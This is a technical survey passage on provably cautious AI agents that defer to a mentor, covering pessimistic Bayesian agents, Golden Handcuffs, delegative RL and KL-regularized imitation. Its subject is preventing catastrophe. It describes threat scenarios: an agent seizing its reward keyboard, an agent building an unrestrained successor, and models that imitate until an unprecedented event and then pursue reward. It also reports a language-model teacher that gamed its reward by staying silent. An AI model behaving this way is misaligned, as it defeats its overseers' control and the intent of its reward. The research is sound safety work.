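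Researchers have also studied learners that get no answer when they abstain. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) consider a stream of random inputs into which an adversary inserts others. Abstentions count against the learner only on the original random inputs. In one version, the learner sees the true answer only when it makes a prediction. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give a nearly optimal method for this version. Their learner narrows down its hypotheses only when it makes a mistake, so the method is no use to an agent whose first mistake may be catastrophic.

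Yu and Blanchard prove a lower bound much like that of Plaut and colleagues, and theirs holds even when the learner sees the true answer after every step. For a very simple class of rules and any α from 0 to 1, some adversary forces the learner to make either at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected abstentions on ordinary inputs over T steps. The case closest to a catastrophe guarantee is α = 0, where a learner that keeps its expected mistakes below 1/32 over the whole run can be made to abstain, on average, on half a million ordinary inputs in a million steps.

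It helps a great deal if the learner knows in advance how the ordinary inputs are distributed. Blanchard and colleagues can then limit it to 48 mistakes and an expected two abstentions on ordinary inputs in a million steps, for classes as simple as the one in the lower bound. That record would be excellent for a spam filter but not for a surgical robot, because a single surgical mistake can be catastrophic.

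The counts for 1,000 hypotheses also depend on the true rule being one of the 1,000. Zhang and Chaudhuri give an example with a single hypothesis, where the true rule differs from it on at most one of infinitely many inputs. A learner that must make no mistakes can then be forced to abstain any number of times, because the exception could be any input whose answer it has not yet seen.

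## Asking when plausible world-models predict disaster

The learners in those counts abstain whenever their remaining hypotheses disagree. An acting agent can ask less often, because many disagreements are about harmless things. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that plans for the worst of the world-models it still finds plausible. It hands control to a mentor if every plan looks hopeless, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better. They proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause a given catastrophe, even if its designers don't tell it what the catastrophe is.

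### How the pessimistic agent chooses

At every step the agent does the following.

1. It updates the weight of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
3. For each policy, it works out the value that each model in this top set predicts and keeps the lowest. As before, value means discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
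4. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. This figure is the agent's pessimistic value, max_π min_ν V_ν^π(h), where ν ranges over the top set and h is the history so far.
5. It either follows that policy or defers to the mentor for this step.

Suppose the agent has four world-models left and must choose between a familiar plan and a new one.

| World-model | Weight | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
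|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all four models. It gets about 0.82 for the new plan and 0.59 for the familiar one, so it tries the new plan. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 also tries the new plan, because models 1 and 2 make up 90% of the weight and the new plan scores higher in both. With β = 0.95, the agent must also include model 3. The worst case is then 0.1 for the new plan and 0.5 for the familiar one, so the agent stays with the familiar plan.

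To decide whether to defer, the agent keeps a separate weighted set of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates their weights only after steps where the mentor acted. At each step, it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value this mentor would achieve in this world. It defers if that value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the drawn mentor would achieve 0.7, the agent defers with probability 10%.

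The agent also defers to the mentor, with certainty, whenever its pessimistic value is zero. This happens when, for every policy, at least one model in the top set predicts no reward ever again. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. They require the real rewards to stay above some small positive number, so that the agent keeps observing that its most pessimistic predictions were wrong and the zero condition stops occurring after a finite number of steps. If the people who run the agent break this rule, the performance results fail but the safety theorem still holds.

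### The safety theorem

Cohen and Hutter describe a catastrophe as an event E, which is a set of histories that each end in an action. E happens when the agent's history, up to and including its latest action, is in that set. They write μ for the true world-model, whereas Plaut and colleagues use that letter for the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The true model's starting weight is w(μ), and its weight after history h is w(μ | h).

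The proof relies on another world-model, μ_E, which agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. A broad enough set of world-models already contains μ_E, so nobody has to write it down.

1. At the start, μ_E has some fraction c_E of the true model's weight.
2. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor at each step. The weight of μ_E is therefore always c_E · w(μ | h).
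3. The models outside the top set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. If μ_E alone weighs more than that, it must be in the top set.
4. While μ_E is in the top set, any policy whose next action would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the agent defers.
5. So the agent can be the first to cause E only if the true model's weight falls to (1 − β)/c_E or below at some point. Bad luck with the evidence can lower that weight, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.
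6. Setting k = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the bound. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

The claim in step 5 is an instance of Doob's martingale inequality. If the true model generates the data, the reciprocal of its weight behaves like a share price in a fair market, where the expected price tomorrow is always today's price. Cohen and Hutter explain that if such a share had more than a 1/k chance of ever rising k-fold, an investor could profit on average by buying it and selling if it rose k-fold, which is impossible in a fair market.

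Step 5 concerns the lowest point the weight ever reaches, so the bound covers the agent's whole life, however long, and the designers can choose β without knowing the horizon T. Guarantees in the form Plaut and colleagues use require more caution for larger T.

Step 1 depends on the agent's set of world-models. Cohen and Hutter let the set contain every model that a computer can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and the theorem then covers every event that a computer can recognize within similar limits. For example, if the agent considers all world-models computable in polynomial time, the theorem covers all events recognizable in polynomial time. A designer therefore needs an upper limit on the computation required to recognize the catastrophe, but doesn't need to define it. In an informal account of the design, Cohen uses the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

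The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. Starting a slow chain of events that leads to E counts as a different event, roughly "the agent has just done something that will probably lead to E". The theorem applies to that event too if it is also easy enough to recognize, but it may well not be, because recognizing it requires predicting the future.

The proof also shows slightly more than the theorem states. The agent can fail only if the true model's weight falls below a threshold, and that threshold depends on E only through c_E. So if the weight never falls below the threshold for one event, the agent will not be the first to cause any other event with an equal or larger c_E. This is good for safety, since the designers may have overlooked some disasters. But the events the agent avoids include harmless and useful ones, because the proof doesn't require E to be bad.

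### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true world-model starts with a weight of 0.001, and c_E is one in a million. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, the designers need

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 10^−11

The agent then has to plan for the worst case over all but one part in a hundred billion of its beliefs.

An initial period in which the mentor chooses every action can increase one of these factors, w(μ). The agent watches and updates its weights, which become its new prior when it takes over. Cohen and Hutter argue that w(μ) could in practice become quite large this way. If it rose to 0.5, the same 1% bound would need only 1 − β = 5 × 10^−9, which is 500 times less strict. The gain in this example can't exceed a factor of 1,000, because w(μ) can't exceed 1. Watching the mentor doesn't change c_E, because μ and μ_E make the same predictions as long as the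 mentor doesn't cause E.

The harder limit is c_E. Many priors over computer programs halve a model's weight for each extra bit in its description, so c_E is roughly 2^−n for an event that takes n bits to describe. A c_E of one in a million corresponds to a 20-bit description, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. For a catastrophe that takes 1,000 bits to describe, or about 125 characters, 1 − β would have to be about 10^−306 even with w(μ) at 0.001.

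Much less pessimism might prevent some of the behaviour that worries researchers. Cohen imagines an agent on a computer in Oxford with two hypotheses about its reward. One is that the reward depends on how satisfied the human operators are, and the other is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that gives the keyboard hypothesis enough weight would seize the keyboard if it could. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its top set would expect this to leave the operators dissatisfied, so the plan has a low worst-case value. β only has to be high enough to include the operator-satisfaction hypothesis, which may have substantial weight. This argument is informal, however, and Cohen and Hutter say that worrying informal arguments deserve more trust than reassuring ones.

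### What the mentor must never do

The theorem rules out only the agent being the first to cause E. If the mentor causes E and the agent keeps receiving positive rewards, those rewards refute μ_E, and the agent may then cause E itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a big red button in a comment on Cohen's informal account. With high probability, the agent will never push the button unless it has seen the mentor push it.

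So the theorem guarantees that the agent and mentor together are safe only if the mentor never causes E. Cohen's Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, summarizes the result as applying to a novel event "that a mentor would never cause". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. In *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, Michael_Cohen granted that if the mentor killed everyone, the combined system would too, but he did not think this counted against the design.

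The mentor does not need to recognize danger. A person might never carry out a long, dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is too complicated to hit upon, and might see nothing wrong while watching a machine do it. Cohen and Hutter think this makes their agent safer than one whose human supervisor steps in when something looks wrong.

Even so, the mentor has to avoid E in situations that it would not have reached alone, as an example from Cohen and Hutter's paper implies. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. They prove that however close β is to 1, heads makes up more than half of all actions in the long run. Let E be the moment when an observer who sees only the actions becomes 99% sure that they are biased towards heads. If the mentor chose every action, E would probably never happen, but with the agent in charge, E is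 certain to happen. By the safety theorem, a very pessimistic agent is unlikely to take the action that finally convinces the observer. So it is usually the mentor who takes that action, when the agent defers near the threshold and the coin lands heads.

In a variant of the theorem, E is any action that the mentor would never take. If a computer can recognize such actions easily enough, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take one. Other agents learn what is safe directly from the mentor's choices, without predicting rewards. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a pessimistic imitator of this kind to restrain a reward-seeking agent.

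### Matching the mentor while asking less

An agent that deferred forever would satisfy the safety theorem, so Cohen and Hutter also prove two results about usefulness. With probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world-model and the mentor's policy.

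In outline, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy were better than the agent's by some fixed margin infinitely often. With probability 1, the weights of the true world-model and the true mentor-model stay above some positive level. The agent therefore keeps drawing this pair, calculates that the mentor would do better, and has at least some fixed chance of deferring. It repeatedly observes the consequences of the mentor's policy, until every model in the top set predicts them accurately. By then, the worst-case value of the mentor's policy is close to its true value. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case, so it must do about as well as the mentor, which contradicts the assumption. The full proof is much longer because the top set can change after every observation.

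Neither result gives a rate of convergence. The agent might need a thousand steps or 10^100 to catch up with its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general. The zero condition eventually stops occurring, but the other queries may continue forever, less and less often.

The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap can easily match its mentor. Protection against traps therefore has to come from the safety theorem.

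### An agent that nobody can run

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent's decisions as closely as one likes, but it is far too slow to use. It has to examine every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to the point where discounting makes the rest negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, it has to look 459 steps ahead. With only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there would be 8^459 sequences, more than 10^414, and the algorithm would have to evaluate them under many world-models.

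In his informal account, Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and suggests replacing the search over world-models with an adversary, a program that receives the agent's plan and looks for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the plan look foolish. The theorem would not automatically apply to this version, because step 4 of the proof requires μ_E to be in the top set when the agent decides. If the adversary failed to find μ_E, the agent could cause E.

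The agent might also be too cautious to be useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem with AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments. Suppose AIXI's prior gives heavy weight to the belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy earns a reasonable amount, AIXI will follow it forever, however much better it could do. This threat has the same form as μ_E, and a very pessimistic agent takes such threats seriously for every simple event that has never happened. The mentor can rule out some of them by doing the new thing and showing that the rewards continue.

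Shah's comment raised the possibility that the agent would always defer if β were high enough for people to be confident of safety. Strictly, this cannot happen, since the probability of deferring goes to zero for any β below 1. But without a rate for that decline, the agent could still defer on nearly every step for longer than anyone would run it. Cohen concedes that he does not know how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism, and that it might never become much better than a human.

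### Mentee and safe exploration without pessimism

Cohen and colleagues designed another agent, Mentee, to accompany their theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee has the same kind of prior over world-models and mentor-models, but when it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward over all its world-models. In the example with four world-models, it would choose the new plan.

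The more Mentee expects to learn per step from letting its mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. It calculates how much its beliefs about the world and the mentor would change on average if the mentor acted for a burst of m steps, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bursts of one step carry half of the weight in this decision, bursts of two steps a sixth, and longer ones progressively less. The rule also counts what the agent expected to learn a few steps earlier, so that it has a reasonable chance of finishing a useful burst once it has started one.

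Cohen and colleagues prove that their agent, Mentee, eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They give the agent a prior with finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount of information to gain. The probability of deferring therefore can't keep returning to some fixed level above zero, because the agent would then gain an infinite amount of information.

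They also tested an approximate version of Mentee, which plans only six moves ahead, in the grid of traps where the three asymptotically optimal agents had failed. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor or any of the three agents, and deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

Mentee has no counterpart to the safety theorem. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while following its own plan if it has drawn the wrong conclusion about a situation it has not seen. The deferral rule does not prevent this, because it measures how much the agent could learn by watching the mentor. Watching the mentor may teach the agent nothing about a dangerous plan that the mentor would never try.

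### Golden Handcuffs

The Golden Handcuffs agent, a design from 2026, also averages over all its world-models but makes novelty unattractive in another way. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. Once the agent has earned high rewards for some time, a new scheme can improve its reward only slightly but might, as far as the agent knows, bring −L forever.

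If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L at every step from now on, its expected value is at most (1 − q) − qL, or 1 − (L + 1)q. When L is a million, a probability of about two in a million lowers this bound to −1. A safety trigger makes the agent yield control to a mentor whenever the best expected value it could achieve is −1 or lower.

The agent may have several mentors. To learn from them, it also hands over control at random. At step t, with probability 1/t^(1/3), it lets a randomly chosen mentor act for a number of steps that grows slowly with t. Over T steps, this exploration takes up at most about T^(2/3) ln T / (4(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is at most about 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion.

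The safety trigger adds, on average, at most L · ln(1/w(μ))/(1 − γ) hand-overs over an unlimited run. Each time a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the models that predicted it lose weight, and this can't go on indefinitely. The limit can still be large, about 69 million hand-overs if L is a million, w(μ) is 0.001 and γ is 0.9.

Golden Handcuffs proves a regret bound that has a rate, unlike the performance results for Mentee and the pessimistic agent. The bound uses the gap at each step between the agent's value and that of the mentor who would do best from the agent's current situation, excluding mentors the agent almost never calls. The sum of the squared gaps grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T, so regret against the best mentor is sublinear. But the bound also contains a term of 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). Each squared gap is at most 1, so the sum is at most T even without the bound. With L at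 a million, the bound improves on that only after more than 10^38 steps.

Their safety theorem resembles the one for the pessimistic agent. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, then the agent's own policy never causes E until one of the mentors has done so. The theorem allows no probability of failure. In the proof for the pessimistic agent, the threat is attached to the true world-model alone and shrinks with it if the evidence is misleading. The prior used for Golden Handcuffs contains a threatening version of every world-model, so whichever models currently fit the data, the threat keeps its share.

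Both agents need a level of caution that grows exponentially with the length of the event's description. The table assumes that c_E is 2^−n for an event of n bits, that w(μ) is 0.001, and that C is zero. The actual value of C depends on the programming language used to measure length and would make L larger.

| Bits needed to describe E | 1 − β for a 1% failure bound (pessimistic agent) | L (Golden Handcuffs) |
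|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^−11 | about 10^6 |
| 100 | about 10^−35 | about 10^30 |
| 1,000 | about 10^−306 | about 10^301 |

If L is larger than the theorem requires, the agent stays cautious even after a mentor has caused E. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the theorem rules out the agent's own policy causing E until E has happened about 36 times. The first time E happens, the agent also yields to a mentor immediately, so mentors who caused a disaster by mistake would have a chance to limit the damage or shut the agent down.

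Golden Handcuffs is even further from a working program than the pessimistic agent, because no algorithm can compute its expected values exactly. It also treats good and bad novelty alike. If E is an achievement beyond all the mentors and L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to bring it about, which limits how far it can surpass them. The theorem again requires that the mentors never cause the catastrophe, even when they take over partway through something the agent or another mentor began.

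The agent might build a successor, another program that pursues reward but is not deterred by −L and lacks the safety trigger. Its designers leave this problem open, and no choice of L obviously solves it. The theorem rules out building such a program only if doing so is a simple enough event that has not happened before, and mentors who write software may already launch new programs routinely. Even if the original agent later defers to a mentor, the mentor may be unable to stop the successor.

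## Treating the mentor's own actions as evidence of safety

The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent avoid an action when their world-models predict that it could end in disaster. Other agents on the prior-based route more simply check whether the mentor might take the action. If the mentor never enters a trap, every action the mentor might take in the current state is safe. The agent therefore only needs to predict the mentor's choices, without knowing what is wrong with the actions the mentor avoids.

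### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy used this test to prove a regret bound for worlds that may contain traps. The agent knows how much reward each state gives but not where its actions lead. It starts with N hypotheses, each pairing a world-model with a guess at the mentor's policy, and gives them equal weight. One of the pairs must be correct.

In every pair, the mentor must also be what Kosoy calls ε-sane for the world it comes with. An ε-sane mentor meets two conditions in every state:

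- It takes only actions that preserve the best reward still achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- With probability above ε, it takes an action that is optimal for anyone who plans far enough ahead.

Such a mentor can be quite bad at the task. With a row of slot machines, where no single pull does lasting harm, a mentor who picks machines at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would earn only average rewards, so Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not the mentor's. Kosoy needed a better mentor in an earlier version of the problem, where only the mentor could see the rewards. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, that mentor had to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other action.

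The agent works as follows.

1. At the start of each stretch of steps, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights. It adopts a policy that is optimal in that hypothesis's world and that the paired mentor follows with probability above ε at each step.
2. Before each action, it checks all the surviving hypotheses. If the mentor might take the action under every one of them, the agent takes it. If there is even one under which the mentor never would, the agent delegates the step.
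3. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the stretch it takes any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates to the mentor when none does.

As long as the correct hypothesis survives, any action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, so it is safe. In the proof, safety doesn't depend on how often the mentor takes an action, so one it chooses once in a thousand visits is as safe as its usual one.

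### Three hypotheses at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot keeps returning to a junction where it can go left, go right or wait. The depot gives a reward and leads back to the junction. The ravine is a trap. The robot has three hypotheses, and the mentor is ε-sane in each, with ε = 0.2.

| Hypothesis | Left leads to | Right leads to | Chance that the mentor goes left | Goes right | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
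| 1 | depot | ravine | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ravine | depot | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | junction | depot | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose hypothesis 2 is true. The robot draws hypothesis 1, whose best action is to go left. Under hypothesis 2 the mentor never goes left, so the robot delegates. It would also have delegated if it had drawn either of the other hypotheses, because their best action is to go right, which the mentor never does under hypothesis 1.

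The mentor waits. This had a probability of 0.5 under all three hypotheses, so the weights stay at one third each and the robot delegates again. This time the mentor goes right and reaches the depot. The probability of this was 0 under hypothesis 1, 0.5 under hypothesis 2 and 0.25 under hypothesis 3, so their weights become 0, 2/3 and 1/3. For the rest of the stretch the robot may go right or wait. From the next stretch on, it always goes right, which is the best action, and one the mentor might take, under both remaining hypotheses.

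The robot never finds out whether the ravine lies to the left. Hypotheses 2 and 3 still differ on that, but the robot has no reason to go left, so it has no reason to ask. It also ends up doing better than its mentor, who waits half the time.

### How many delegations the agent needs

Each delegation teaches the agent something on average. In the typical case, two surviving hypotheses each have a weight of at least η, and the mentor takes the proposed action with probability above ε under the first but never under the second. If the mentor takes the action, the agent rules out the second hypothesis; otherwise, the first loses weight. Kosoy shows that the expected information per delegation is at least of order ηε. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). For the robot, with η = 0.05, this is about 110, up to a constant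 factor.

The agent discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold η, which is kept above zero. Otherwise the agent might go on delegating because of a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion. But it may also discard the correct hypothesis, with a probability at most of order ηN, averaged over the hypotheses. A lower threshold makes the agent safer but means more delegations.

The best compromise depends on the discount factor γ. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter to the agent, so a γ closer to 1 means a longer horizon. With the best choice of η, as γ approaches 1,

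- regret, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4);
- the number of delegations is, with high probability, of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

If we ignore all other factors, an agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead would have a regret of 0.1 and delegate 10 times. One that looks 100 million steps ahead would have a regret of 0.01 and delegate 100 times. Since an agent that falls into a trap early loses a fixed share of all future reward, the chance of an early fall goes to zero along with the regret.

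The other factors are large, however. The regret bound grows like N^(3/2), up to a logarithm. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and non-fatal errors cause no loss, an agent with ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1 must look more than about 28 million steps ahead before the bound drops below 1, the worst possible regret. With 1,000 hypotheses, it must look about 8 × 10^19 steps ahead.

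The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designers must know γ beforehand to set the agent's parameters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, conceded in its announcement, *New paper* (2019), that the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". MIRI also described results that Kosoy had left out of the paper. In one variant, the agent can limit catastrophes that its mentor could not have limited alone, and in another, under further assumptions, nothing ever corrupts the mentor's advice.

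### An imitator that asks with the leftover probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that pursues no reward and only tries to act as its mentor would. The world can be of any kind and never resets. The mentor may choose its actions at random, and its choices may depend on the whole history. The agent has a finite or countably infinite set of models of the mentor, which must include the true one.

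1. It ranks the mentor-models by weight. Only steps on which the mentor acted affect the weights.
2. It forms a top set of models. A model belongs if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the agent asks the mentor to act.

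Suppose a car has three models of its mentor in some difficult traffic situation.

| Mentor-model | Weight | Brake | Steer | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, all three models are in the top set. The car brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.2, never accelerates on its own, and asks the mentor with probability 0.3. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three models and accelerate with probability 0.05, even if model 1 is right and the mentor would never accelerate here.

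Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. While it is in the set, the agent is no more likely than the mentor to choose any given action by itself, because the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action can't be above the true one. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, there is at least a 99% chance that the agent never chooses an action that the mentor would never take.

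It is harder to bound the probability of events that the mentor might cause but probably wouldn't. When the agent asks the mentor with probability θ, the total probability of an action, whether the agent or the mentor chooses it, is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the mentor alone. These factors multiply across steps. If θ is 0.1 on each of 100 steps, the product is about 13,800, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the mentor alone has at most about a one-in-73,000 chance with the agent involved.

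The final bound depends on how much the agent asks. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of θ³ over all steps has an expected value of at most

s = |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions. A finite sum means that θ goes to zero. Now take any event in the first t steps that would have probability p if the mentor always acted. With the agent in charge and the true model in the top set throughout, its probability is at most about

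t²s / (ln(t²s/27p))³

leaving out a smaller correction in the denominator. The theorem also requires that the environment and the mentor respond in the same way whoever chose an action.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are two actions and 100 steps, and the agent has watched its mentor until w is 0.5. With α = 0.005, the bound falls below 1% only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about 10^(−42,800). The guarantee is therefore useful only for things the mentor would never do, not even very rarely.

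In a simulation, the agent needed far less help than the theorem allows. It learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if given strong evidence that someone was misjudging their tastes. The agent considered about half a million mentor-models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the mentor for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on 4% of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit. With the settings used, s is about 2 × 10^50.

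Critics have argued over how many questions such an agent would need to ask in practice. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this issue in a reply to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post that introduced the imitator. If there are N equally likely models, and each wrong one predicts the mentor perfectly except on one occasion, when it recommends something catastrophic, then the agent has to ask on every occasion, about N times in all. Christiano thought the true model's prior weight might be below 2^(−10^14), which would make N impossibly large.

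Cohen agreed that no better bound is possible in this case and that his own bound is worse, growing like the fourth power of 1/w when α is set in proportion to w. But he found the case far-fetched, because most wrong models would mispredict something as ordinary as the next paragraph of a text and quickly lose their weight. The remaining models would be those that predict the mentor well until there is a chance to do harm.

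Kosoy proposed a rule that needs fewer questions when there are two actions and the mentor never chooses at random. The agent asks only if the models on the two sides are so evenly balanced that the harmful ones could change the result. If the harmful models have total prior weight m, this takes roughly log(1/m) + m/w questions. With m at 10^(−5) and w at 10^(−6), that is about 27, compared with up to a million in Christiano's example. Christiano accepted the argument but thought it quite possible that m/w is 2^100 or more. A practical version of the agent depends on that ratio, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

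### Why staying close to an ordinary imitator can fail

Training language models also involves imitation. Developers commonly take a model that has learned to predict human text and train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, called the base policy. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the agent's actions under its own policy to that under the base policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 10 nats correspond to a ratio of about 22,000.

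If the base policy gives an action zero probability, the penalty for taking it is infinite. So an agent that had to stay close to a trusted human's actual policy would never take an action that the human would never take. But the base policy only imitates the human, and a careful imitator assigns zero probability to very few actions. In the driving example, the penalty for always accelerating in that situation is infinite relative to the mentor in model 1, but only about 3 nats relative to the ordinary Bayesian imitator.

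In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove that this gets worse in new situations. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian whose models are computer programs, and it gives shorter programs more weight. Let E be any event that has never happened before.

1. Take any model of the trusted humans and change it so that it predicts the same behaviour until E happens, and near-optimal pursuit of reward from then on.
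2. The changed program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, most of which describe E and the reward. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
4. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on models in which the humans start maximizing reward. The agent can do exactly that for a KL divergence of at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

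The changed models resemble μ_E, the model that keeps the pessimistic agent safe by predicting zero reward after E. Evidence can't refute either kind of model in advance. That uncertainty makes the pessimistic agent more careful, but here it allows the agent to act.

More training data hardly helps, because there will always be simple events that have never happened before, such as reaching step one trillion, which takes only a few words to describe. The agent can imitate people until then, using little or none of its permitted deviation from the base policy, and use all of it afterwards. Limiting total variation, another common measure of distance, doesn't solve the problem either. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human.

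The danger in this argument comes from an agent that searches for rewarding behaviour to which the imitator assigns a small probability. Sampling from the imitator would rarely produce such behaviour. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced program trained only to imitate humans could cause human extinction.

### The teacher who stopped talking

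In 2024, Cohen and his co-authors looked for a similar effect in a language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, as the base policy for an agent playing a teacher. The same model, without further training, played the student. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

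A total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation limited how far the teacher could depart from the base policy. The policy's architecture enforced the limit, and the budget rose gradually from zero during training. Three training runs used 20 nats and four used 10, one of which the researchers left out because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. The 20-nat teachers used much of their budget early on to establish this pattern, and staying silent after that took little more. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat teachers didn't have enough budget for that switch, and they fell silent less reliably.

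GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of conversations. The margins of error were about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First one judged better | First one judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

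Doubling conversation length without raising the budget halved the divergence allowed per token. Yet empty replies remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A developer who watches only the average divergence per token could miss this.

A budget of 10 nats would fit human behaviour only if about one in 22,000 recorded conversations had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence, and the researchers found even that rate implausible. So the trained teacher models had stayed close to the imitator while moving further from human behaviour. This supports the claim that simple behaviour uses little of a KL budget even when it is unlike human behaviour. The experiment didn't involve an unprecedented event or test whether near-optimal behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem also requires. The researchers considered the language models of the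 time too weak to show the full failure.

### A base policy that asks for help

The proposed fix is to measure the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda instead. As long as the true mentor-model is in the top set, this imitator gives each action a probability no higher than the mentor's. Lowering the probabilities in the base policy can only raise the KL divergence, so any agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the mentor. If the mentor would never take an action, the agent can't take it while keeping the KL divergence finite.

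The imitator's probabilities may sum to much less than 1, in which case no ordinary policy is close to the imitator. In the driving example, they sum to 0.7. A car that always had to choose an action would use at least 0.36 nats at each such step, so a budget of 20 nats would last at most 56 such steps. The agent must therefore be able to ask the mentor instead of acting.

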